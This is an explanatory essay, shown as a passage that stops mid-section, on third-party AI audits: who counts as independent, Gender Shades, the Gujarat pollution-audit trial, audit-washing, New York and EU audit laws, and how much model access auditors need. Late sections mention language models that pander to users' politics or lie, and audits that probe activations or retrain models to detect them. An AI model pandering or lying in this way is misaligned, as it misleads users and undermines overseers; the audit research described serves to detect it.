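# Third-party AI audits as Deborah Raji, Jakob Mökander and other audit scholars see them

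## What an AI audit is and why scholars want outsiders to do it

An AI audit checks how an AI system, or the organisation behind it, performs against stated expectations, claims or standards. The system may be a hiring tool, a face-recognition service, a social network's ranking algorithm or a large language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot. The standard may be a law, a contract clause, the maker's own advertising or a level of accuracy that the auditor thinks everyone is owed. Companies, governments, journalists, academics and campaign groups all do work called AI auditing. The field of study dates back only to about 2014, when Christian Sandvig and colleagues published *Auditing Algorithms*.

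Much of the argument since then has been about the auditor more than the test. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jakob Mökander, who began studying AI audits at the Oxford Internet Institute, belong to a loose group of scholars who think an audit is only as good as the institutions around it: who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, who certifies the auditor and what happens after the findings. They disagree on some points, including what "external" means.

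### Who counts as an outsider

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, adopt an older convention that sorts audits by who performs them. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner or someone the partner hires checks it, as when a public agency has to test software for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, someone engages an ostensibly independent party to check it, usually under existing standards.

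The word "ostensibly" matters because third-party audits can be either internal or external oversight. The same authors call oversight internal if the people doing it have an employment or contractual relationship with the auditee (the company or body under audit), and external if they have neither.

An audit can be both third-party and internal. In 2018 Facebook engaged a non-profit organisation, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess how its entry into Myanmar had affected human rights. Raji and her co-authors give this as an example of a third-party audit, but Facebook hired the assessor under a contract, which makes the work internal under the other distinction. An official of the US Food and Drug Administration who examines a medical AI tool before it goes on sale is both third-party and external. A journalist who tests the same tool uninvited is also external, although by convention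 her work does not count as an audit.

Other authors define the terms differently. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) calls any auditor with a contract internal, even the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires. It counts journalists and academics as auditors, along with a company's own staff if they are separate from the engineers who built the system. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) calls an audit external when an independent third party conducts it and internal when the company's own audit function does. So a company that pays a consultancy to examine its model may have had an external audit in Mökander's vocabulary and an internal one in Raji's. Anyone who reads a statute or press release promising an "independent" audit therefore has to ask whether the auditor has a contract with the company.

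Raji and her co-authors give several reasons for wanting outside auditors. Staff auditors start from their employer's principles and legal exposure, which steers them towards the worries of customers and regulators. The maker of a policing tool, for example, will think more about the officers who use it than about the neighbourhood they patrol. Insiders also drift towards problems that are easy to measure. Critics made that complaint about Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue, saying they talked about fairness but neglected privacy, misinformation or whether the product worked. Public bodies miss problems too. By Raji and colleagues' account, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested commercial face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, until an outside study embarrassed the industry.

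### Gender Shades and its follow-up

That study was Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested only how accurately online services sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ labelled photographs of faces "male" or "female". Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that darker- and lighter-skinned men and women would all be well represented. A dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the photographs through all three services, with no more access than an ordinary customer had, and counted the errors.

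Taken whole, the services looked respectable, with between 87.9% and 93.7% of labels correct. The breakdown by group looked very different.

| Error rate, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa to check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments explained the pattern. South Africa's official portraits were as sharp as the European ones and showed people of many skin types, and the pattern still held. Every mistake that Microsoft's service made on the South African pictures was on a darker-skinned woman.

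In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos to the original three companies. All three companies named in 2018 had released new versions of their systems. Their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%, while neither mislabelled any lighter-skinned men.

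Buolamwini and Gebru had sent their paper to the companies in December 2017, before the names became public in February. IBM released a new version in 66 days, Microsoft in 189 and Face++ in 190, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced their updates. This is decent evidence that the study prompted the repairs, at least at those two firms. Raji and Buolamwini also suggest that naming several rivals at once put competitive pressure on each of them, but this is harder to establish. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so Raji and Buolamwini accept that they can't tell how fast those two were improving. Kairos had also responded publicly to the original study, which makes it a poor control. With only five companies, none of them picked at random, the comparison is much better evidence that the named companies improved a lot and quickly than that naming them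 was the cause.

The auditors were not fully independent either. Buolamwini was measuring the effect of her own audit, and Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, part of one of the three audited companies, when the original study came out. A strict definition of "external" would rule out that tie.

Raji, Gebru and others tested a second set of faces for *Saving Face* (2020) and again found smaller gaps at companies that had already faced an audit, which is evidence against the suspicion that those companies had merely tuned their products to the parliamentary portraits. But Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps on gender classification, the task on which both had by then faced public audits. *Saving Face* suggests that outside audits may push companies to repair only what outsiders publicly test. NIST later examined 189 algorithms and found that on a different task, checking whether two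 photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM's repair work also raised a problem of consent, because the company built a more varied dataset from pictures on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to appear in one.

The gap between IBM's results and the outsiders' is better evidence for outside audits than the headline numbers are. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. Neither figure is false, but a reader who saw only IBM's would have thought the software much more accurate on darker-skinned women.

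### How often audits change anything

Gender Shades is a famous success, which makes it a poor guide to what most audits are like. To study more typical audits, Abeba Birhane, Ryan Steed, Victor Ojewale, Briana Vecchione and Raji gathered 341 academic studies from computing conferences held between 2018 and 2022 and sorted them by subject. Most examined a product, model or algorithm. Others examined datasets, or the whole "ecosystem" of people and institutions around a system, as when researchers held workshops with families and front-line workers affected by child-welfare algorithms. The remaining papers were about auditing itself. The team then read reports and web pages from law firms, consultancies, corporate auditors, journalists, civil society groups and governments, and noted the setting, the methods and any documented consequence.

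They answer that only "a subset" of audit studies leads to accountability, and that real effects on companies or policy are "fairly uncommon". They give no percentage, and it is hard to see how they could have, because the effects of academic work were mostly unclear at the time of publication and they deliberately used a broad definition of an effect, which included press coverage of an overlooked harm. The percentages they do report are for words in abstracts. Some form of the word "bias" appears in 32.5% of the abstracts of product audits, and "accountability" in 14%. For ecosystem audits, "accountability" appears in 33.3%, but that is only five of 15 abstracts.

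Journalists got the best results. Investigations by the American outlets ProPublica and The Markup helped bring about a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. They also helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, helped get two algorithms withdrawn, one that graded A-level exams and another that sorted visa applications. Regulators with enforcement powers also got results. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, for example, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Birhane and colleagues found few such results from consultancies. HireVue dropped facial analysis from its hiring tools after an audit by the consultancy ORCAA, but only after a campaign group had filed a formal complaint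 with the Federal Trade Commission.

This is weaker evidence in favour of outsiders than it seems, because Birhane's team chose prominent outlets and organisations outside academia, which are prominent partly because their investigations had consequences. Hired auditors mostly work in confidence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that most AI audits are internal, so examples do not always become public. If a consultant privately persuaded a client to drop a bad product, the team would have had no record of it to find.

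The team thinks an audit's goal, target, scope and communication matter more than who conducts it or when, and does not conclude that outsiders do better. Insiders see a system early but struggle to make colleagues act on their findings, while outsiders can publish freely but companies can ignore them or retaliate. The most successful audits named a specific target and made a specific demand, a description that fits Gender Shades well. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) makes the related point that an audit needs a stated problem and goal as well as a method. It also repeats the team's warning about audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look safer, fairer or more lawful than it is.

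### What other industries' audits look like

If the type of auditor does not settle the matter, perhaps the arrangements around the audit do. Raji had already pursued that idea in 2022 with Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho of Stanford University. For *Outsider Oversight* they took 13 audit schemes from other fields, almost all of them American regulatory programmes, and described each by five design features:

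- **Target and scope:** how the scheme picks whom to audit, and for what.
- **Independence:** who selects and pays the auditor, and whether auditors must rotate between clients.
- **Auditor privileges:** access to premises and records, and protection against retaliation.
- **Professional standards:** rules of method and conduct, and accreditation, which is formal recognition that an auditor is competent and independent.
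- **Action after the audit:** recommendations, and whether anyone must publish the findings.

They then went through the empirical research on each feature and drew recommendations for AI from it.

Two rows of their table show how much arrangements called "third-party audits" can differ. Under US federal law, an accredited private laboratory must test every toy meant for children aged 12 or under. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, the work consists of laboratory tests, and nobody has to publish the results. Every nursing home in the public Medicare and Medicaid programmes also faces recurring checks, but the regulator selects and pays public inspectors to do them. The inspectors visit the home, read clinical records and interview people, and the public can see the results.

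An AI audit can easily be less independent than an audit under the toy scheme. The authors judge that an audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" when the auditee picks and pays the auditor, decides the scope and the access, and faces few consequences from the findings. The toy scheme accredits its auditors, as does every other third-party scheme in their survey that lets the auditee choose the auditor. All 13 schemes also give auditors some way to see confidential information. In 2022, an outsider auditing an AI system could not count on having either accreditation or access to such information.

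Raji and colleagues admit that their evidence, which comes from many fields, is selective and incomplete. It mixes government inspections with private audits and mainly concerns the United States. They also reviewed the research on each feature separately, so how the features interact remains untested. Access, for instance, may matter only when the auditor is also independent. This is a serious gap in an argument about institutions, because a legislature has to adopt the features as a package. The table records how each scheme works but not its results, so it gives no grounds for thinking that oversight works better for nursing homes than for toys.

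### Mökander's three layers

Mökander, by contrast, started with ethics-based auditing, the subject of his 2021 papers with the philosopher Luciano Floridi and others. This approach involves judging a system against ethical principles as well as legal requirements. He made a case study of it at the drug company AstraZeneca, which supported his doctoral research with a studentship. In 2023 he, Jonas Schuett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Floridi turned to large language models. Earlier audit procedures assumed that a system had a known purpose, but a language model can draft letters, write code or answer medical questions, and its developer cannot foresee everything that other firms will build on it. The four researchers therefore proposed auditing language models at three levels.

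A *governance audit* examines the developer. Auditors review whether its procedures and risk management are adequate, document how it built the model and from what data, and map who is responsible for what. A *model audit* examines the language model after its initial training and before release. Mökander and his co-authors propose testing at least four properties: performance across many tasks, robustness to unexpected or hostile inputs, information security (how hard it is to extract training data) and truthfulness. To test truthfulness, an auditor might use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, although a good score does not guarantee truthful answers in a specialised field. An *application audit* examines a product built on the model. Auditors check whether the product's purpose is lawful and within the developer's intended uses. They also assess its effects on users,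 both before launch and continuously afterwards.

Mökander and his co-authors argue that governance, model and application audits work only in combination. For example, if model auditors find that a language model is unreliable on drug doses, their report should reach whoever audits a symptom checker built on that model, who can then check that its designers took the weakness into account. Logs of what the symptom checker told patients should go back to the model's developer and inform the next version. Governance auditors should check that the developer has a working procedure for using these logs.

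This scheme is a blueprint that Mökander and colleagues derived from more than 20 interviews and a review of 126 documents. They did not try it out on a company. They concede that truthfulness and robustness are hard to measure validly, and that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Audits also cannot address every harm. If a capable model puts translators out of work, for example, the model has not malfunctioned, and the remedy is political. They add that governance audits make sense only while few organisations can train such models. No set of institutions yet exists to carry out the scheme.

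Mökander and his co-authors differ most from Raji on how closely auditors should work with developers. They want independent third parties at every layer, for reasons she would recognise: internal auditors may collude with the company, and executives may ignore findings that threaten the business. But they also hold that audits of language models require "active collaboration", in which the developer contributes its expertise and the auditors help shape future models. To support the claim that collaboration works best, they cite Michael Power's *The Audit Society*, a 1997 book about auditing in general. Raji and her co-authors examined a similar arrangement, a "cooperative audit" of the hiring-software company Pymetrics, and judged that letting the company help frame the questions had compromised the auditors' independence.

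Mökander's paper leaves open who should do the auditing. It lists five possibilities, including a government agency, an international organisation and private firms that the developer chooses and pays, and finds advantages and drawbacks in each. After reviewing research on payment in other industries, Raji's team is much more wary of the private firms, writing that "auditors should ideally not be selected or paid directly by auditees."

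The 2023 paper says that an auditing procedure is only as good as the institution delivering it, but shortly afterwards it says that the effectiveness of its own approach does not depend on institutional design. These claims cannot both be right. The paper does suggest that developers establish and fund an independent industry body to conduct or commission the audits. That would make auditors less dependent on a single paying client, as Raji also wants, but the industry as a whole would still pay for its own audits.

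## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and how audits mislead

A company that buys an audit can influence the result at every stage without asking anyone to lie, starting with the decision whether to have an audit at all. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the American auditing firm ORCAA, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that she most often loses work because of lawyers. They worry that if she finds a problem nobody can fix, the company can no longer plead ignorance. Companies that expect bad results therefore have a reason to avoid audits.

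A company that commissions an audit can choose among auditors, which gives auditors who want the work a reason to be known for leniency. The contract sets which product the auditor examines, what standard applies and which records the auditor can use. An auditor hired to check a hiring tool only for race and sex bias might not check whether it picks good workers. The company may also want to see the report before the public does. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing firm Parity and later worked at Twitter, told The Markup that she had refused audits on those terms. Nondisclosure agreements cover almost all reports, so the company usually decides what outsiders can read.

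Raji and colleagues think this kind of audit may work no differently from a first-party one. Payment is only one of the ways the auditee controls it, and few studies separate payment from the others.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on these arrangements comes from Indian factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with Gujarat state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

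This scheme's rules already included several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could bar an auditor who filed false reports. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of plant in the sample, would have cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

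The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Four things changed for auditors at the treated plants:

- The researchers assigned each auditor to a plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
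- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also retested a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors at these plants had reported that 7% of readings for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, were over the legal limit. The colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly passed 29% of readings.

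The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked at treated and untreated plants at the same time reported more violations at the treated ones, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued at treated plants, where 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

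The treated plants responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders. The estimate depends partly on a few untreated plants with extreme readings. It drops to 0.14 or 0.11 when the researchers cap those readings, although they give good reasons for thinking the readings are genuine.

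The trial cannot show how much of this came from changing who paid, because the four changes were introduced together and the sample was too small to test them separately. The researchers also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. A flat fee from a pool helps little if the plant can still shop around for a friendly auditor, and an auditor who fears no retest can take a higher fee and carry on as before. There is some evidence for the accuracy bonus in particular, because the pollution that auditors reported at treated plants jumped just as the bonus began. But everyone in the treated group got the bonus at the same time, so this evidence is not experimental.

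As Raji and colleagues say, audits in the trial were more accurate when a common pool, rather than the audited firm, paid for them. But their description gives the pool too much credit, because the trial also used random assignment, retests and bonuses. The trial is strong evidence for taking control of the audit away from the audited firm, but weak evidence about the effect of payment alone.

Gujarat later changed its rules so that plants still pay for audits but no longer choose their auditors. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from the research network to which the four economists belong, announced that the rules require random assignment and checks on auditors' work. Software has assigned the auditors since March 2015, and plants pay a fixed fee, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.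 This design is cheaper than a public fund and perhaps nearly as good, but the economists did not test it.

### Choice, side business and familiarity

Evidence from other trades fills some of the gaps. In research that Raji and colleagues reviewed, car owners who could choose where to have their emissions tested chose lenient inspectors and were less likely to return to a station that had failed their car. Inspectors who want repeat business learn to be lenient, even if no customer asks for a favour.

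Auditors are more tempted to be lenient when they also sell the client other services, or hope to. Emissions test stations with more chances to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that broke the limits. A notorious example is Enron, the American energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. It paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well, and many observers think Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to the failure. However, one study found that the hope of selling other services did not affect the quality of the independent expert reports that accounting firms wrote for takeover targets.

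Familiarity can also make an auditor less strict. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Changing who pays might not fix this, since a publicly paid inspector can also come to like the people at a factory.

### Audit-washing

A weak audit can do harm beyond missing a fault, because the company may use it to reassure people who would otherwise have kept asking questions. Birhane's team warned about this practice, called audit-washing. The law professor Ellen Goodman and the policy researcher Julia Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, treat it as a successor to greenwashing and ethics-washing, in which a company takes credit for environmental or ethical work it has not done. Critics had made the same complaint about HireVue in 2021, calling it ethics-washing.

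HireVue sells software that employers use to assess job candidates, often from recorded interviews. In April and May 2020, ORCAA audited one use of that software, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers (ORCAA, 2021). The following January, a HireVue press release quoted ORCAA's finding that the company's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had interviewed HireVue's staff, customers, job candidates and experts on fairness about their concerns, but had not examined the software's code or training data.

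VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reported that Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, accused the company of mischaracterising the audit and of wanting "favorable press" more than honest self-examination. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors AI systems for bias, called ORCAA's analysis thoughtful but told The Markup that turning it into marketing undermined the whole field.

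HireVue disputed most of this. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access, and that the press release had made the narrow scope clear. The chief executive, Kevin Parker, defended the audit as part of a "focus on transparency" in Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). HireVue also hired a second firm, Landers Workforce Science, to examine whether its assessments were valid, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). ORCAA's audit did have some substance, since it recommended that HireVue tell candidates more about how the software would screen their answers.

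Raji and colleagues nonetheless say that HireVue controlled the scope of the audit and that people had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the results. HireVue says it made the report public. O'Neil could have said who narrowed the audit, but she told The Markup that she could not comment. Outsiders judging the auditor's independence therefore had to rely largely on HireVue's account. If that account is right, the auditor chose the narrow scope, and the publicity was the misleading step.

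Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, let researchers from Northeastern University examine its source code in 2020, which neither of HireVue's auditors did. Wilson and colleagues (2021) presented this "cooperative audit" as a method for outside auditors to use with willing companies, distinct from both checks by a company's own staff and tests run without the company's knowledge. The researchers checked whether the tool met Pymetrics's own interpretation of US guidelines on employee selection. That is a fair way to check a company's claim, but it doesn't show whether the interpretation is correct or whether the tool finds people who do the job well. Raji and her co-authors object to the company's part in framing the questions and note that its contract restricted what the auditors could share.

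The face-recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy for every demographic group and attributed its method of measurement to the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group. A company that uses another group's method can benefit from that group's reputation, whether or not the group has checked anything. Raji and colleagues point out that Clearview's accuracy claim also did not address the ethical and legal objections to how it had gathered its photographs of faces, which had led to legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union.

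### Two laws that leave the choice with the auditee

Legislators have started to require audits, including for companies that would prefer to avoid them. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that employers use in hiring and promotion decisions. An employer must have an independent auditor check the software for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about its use. Raji and colleagues had complained that the city's proposal did not specify who would select or vet the auditor. The final rules exclude auditors who helped build the software or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

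Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law leaves employers to judge whether their software plays a large enough part in decisions to be covered, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no report is breaking the rules, has decided that they do not apply, or uses no such software.

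Nearly all the published audits showed an impact ratio above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, and American employment lawyers often treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign. Wright and colleagues suggest that the high ratios may result from employers' discretion over whether the law covers their tools, since an employer with a bad audit has a reason to decide that it doesn't. The public record could therefore mislead even if no auditor falsified readings the way the Gujarat auditors did.

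Official enforcement has done little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The platform also selects the auditor, an arrangement that Raji and colleagues criticised in the draft law. The final text bars auditors who have sold the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the previous 12 months, forbids fees that depend on the result, and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with one platform. Gujarat's limit was three years, and false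 reporting was still widespread there. The Indian evidence suggests that Article 37 addresses the lesser pressures on auditors but not the main one, their hope that the client will choose them again.

### What could replace the client's cheque

Raji and colleagues would prefer a regulator or an accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay. They also suggest that an oversight board could decide whether auditors must rotate and could forbid them to sell other services. The ban is probably the easiest of these measures to adopt, and American financial regulation already restricts such sales. But an auditor that sells only audits still has a reason to please its client, because it wants to be hired again the next year.

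A more serious drawback of rotation is that a departing auditor takes away knowledge that a successor may need months to rebuild. Raji and her co-authors give the example of housing advertisements on a large platform, where understanding the data alone could take a long time. The evidence from finance is mixed. One study found few benefits when the lead partner on an audit changed, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years afterwards, which suggests that new partners notice errors. Research on food inspectors is also mixed, since frequent contact with a business may improve their expertise but also makes coercion and bribery more likely. Duflo and colleagues themselves suggest that assignments longer than a year may work better where an auditor must put a lot of effort into learning about a client. So it seems better for a regulator to make long assignments,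 without giving the auditee any say in them, than to rotate auditors frequently.

A regulator can assign auditors only if there are enough competent ones. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year of the trial, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. AI has far fewer specialists, at least for the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that organisations assessing the safety of such models employ only a few hundred people to do so full time. Random assignment from so small a pool would keep sending the same few people to the same few companies, and some would lack the right expertise.

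Someone also has to finance a fund. In an appendix on alternatives to payment by the auditee, Brundage and colleagues list insurers, pools administered by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, industry-wide levies, and mixtures of these. They most want to explore payment by insurers or regulators. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it should want an accurate report more than a flattering one. But this only helps with harms the insurer would have to pay for, and the same paper mentions insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. A levy avoids that problem and need not be large. The Gujarat researchers estimate that their reform, including the extra pollution control, cost about $1,300 a plant against benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. Brundage and colleagues endorse none of the alternatives and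 recommend more research because they find so little evidence on them.

A fund would also leave assessors dependent on developers for access. Many outside assessors of advanced models are partly funded by philanthropy, but they still need the developer's permission to see the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may put subtle pressure on them to avoid findings that could jeopardize their access.

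Readers could allow for such ties if they knew about them, and disclosure is easier than any of the other remedies, but it is rare. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, some by developers and some by outside bodies. Only three gave any details of how the organisation had selected its auditors, what conflicts of interest they had or what their contracts said. Even those details mostly concerned people recruited to provide a human score for comparison, not the evaluators. All three reports came from developers. The seven by outside evaluators, including the non-profit METR and the UK's AI safety institute, scored zero on this point. Staufer and colleagues graded what the reports disclosed, not how the evaluators behaved, so a zero doesn't suggest that anyone was compromised, only that a reader of the report could not have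 checked.

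## What auditors may see and who certifies them

Even an auditor chosen by a regulator and paid from a common fund could do little if the company did not let her see the system. Raji and colleagues call the lack of access to data and algorithms "the most significant vulnerability" of AI auditing.

### How companies keep outsiders out

People who study a product without its maker's permission often have to collect data with automated software or ask volunteers to share what they see, and either can bring legal trouble. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying how it delivered ads. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society watchdogs.

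American auditors who break a site's terms of service have also had to worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the act. But a journalist interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) said that courts were divided and that auditors still faced legal risk.

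Outsiders invited by a company do not always get the information they need. Facebook agreed to share data with a group of social scientists, then sent it late and incomplete, without a clear key to the variables. Companies can also choose what an invited auditor sees. One analysis found that audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

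Companies that refuse auditors access usually cite trade secrets. Raji and colleagues reply that auditors in other fields also see confidential information, and that an auditor can test a system without taking possession of it, which they call mediated access. Their example is NIST's face recognition tests, in which companies run their models through an interface that the agency specifies. They propose that an oversight board vet the auditors given this access and limit each one to what the audit needs. This arrangement answers the objection about secrecy, but it doesn't ensure that auditors test for the right things. NIST, for example, long neglected demographic differences.

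Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can vet researchers and then require a very large platform or search engine to give them data for studying systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to elections or children. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

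Journalists and commercial auditing firms do not qualify for vetting as such, and a campaign group qualifies only if it counts as a research organisation. A weaker provision lets researchers at other non-profit bodies collect data that is already public on the platform. Raji and colleagues had objected to the draft law's focus on academics, who may prefer novel questions to the ones that affected communities need answered. The final text is somewhat broader, but it still leaves out most of the journalists whose investigations got the best results in Birhane's review, and it does not help anyone who wants to audit a hiring tool.

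### How much access is enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability a language model gives each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values it computes while producing an answer), and can train it further. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

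Their main argument is that a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so black-box tests can find failures but cannot show that none remain. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input will push the model towards a bad answer, rather than guess. She can also train the model on a few harmful examples to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

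Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, she can only try many conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, she can check whether the model's activations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, the model is unlikely to pander in this way even in conversations she never tried. Casper and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the tools for reading activations are imperfect.

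To prevent leaks, they suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely, without copying the weights, or in a secure room at the company. Confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors would add protection. They also say a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audited HireVue, disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She argues that an audit should establish whether a system is treating people badly, and that the engineers who will fix it should find out why. An auditor paid to do both would have a reason to find problems that she could fix. O'Neil also says that black-box auditors don't have to guess at inputs. She uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people.

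Those records go beyond what Casper and colleagues mean by black-box access, so the two sides are closer than O'Neil's title suggests. The two sides also have different systems in mind. A hiring tool makes one kind of decision and leaves a history of it, whereas a new language model has no history before release and can do harm in ways nobody has yet recorded.

Cen and Alur take a middle position in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), arguing that black-box access should be the legal minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit. They say the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice, but this is true only if the company passes on the system's real answers.

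### An experiment on access, data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated that problem and two others. A small neural network, called a probe, served as the auditor in each simulation. The researchers varied how deep the probe's access to the audited model went, how many queries or transcripts it had, and, as a measure of computing power, how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it contained.

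| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | about 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access, mostly to one hidden layer |

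The lowest level of access included only the model's output. The next level added the model's raw score or, for language models, a summary of its word probabilities. Higher levels added the activations in its hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers trained probes for every combination of the three resources and recorded the best result for each. They then drew curves through combinations that gave equally good audits. Where a curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another.

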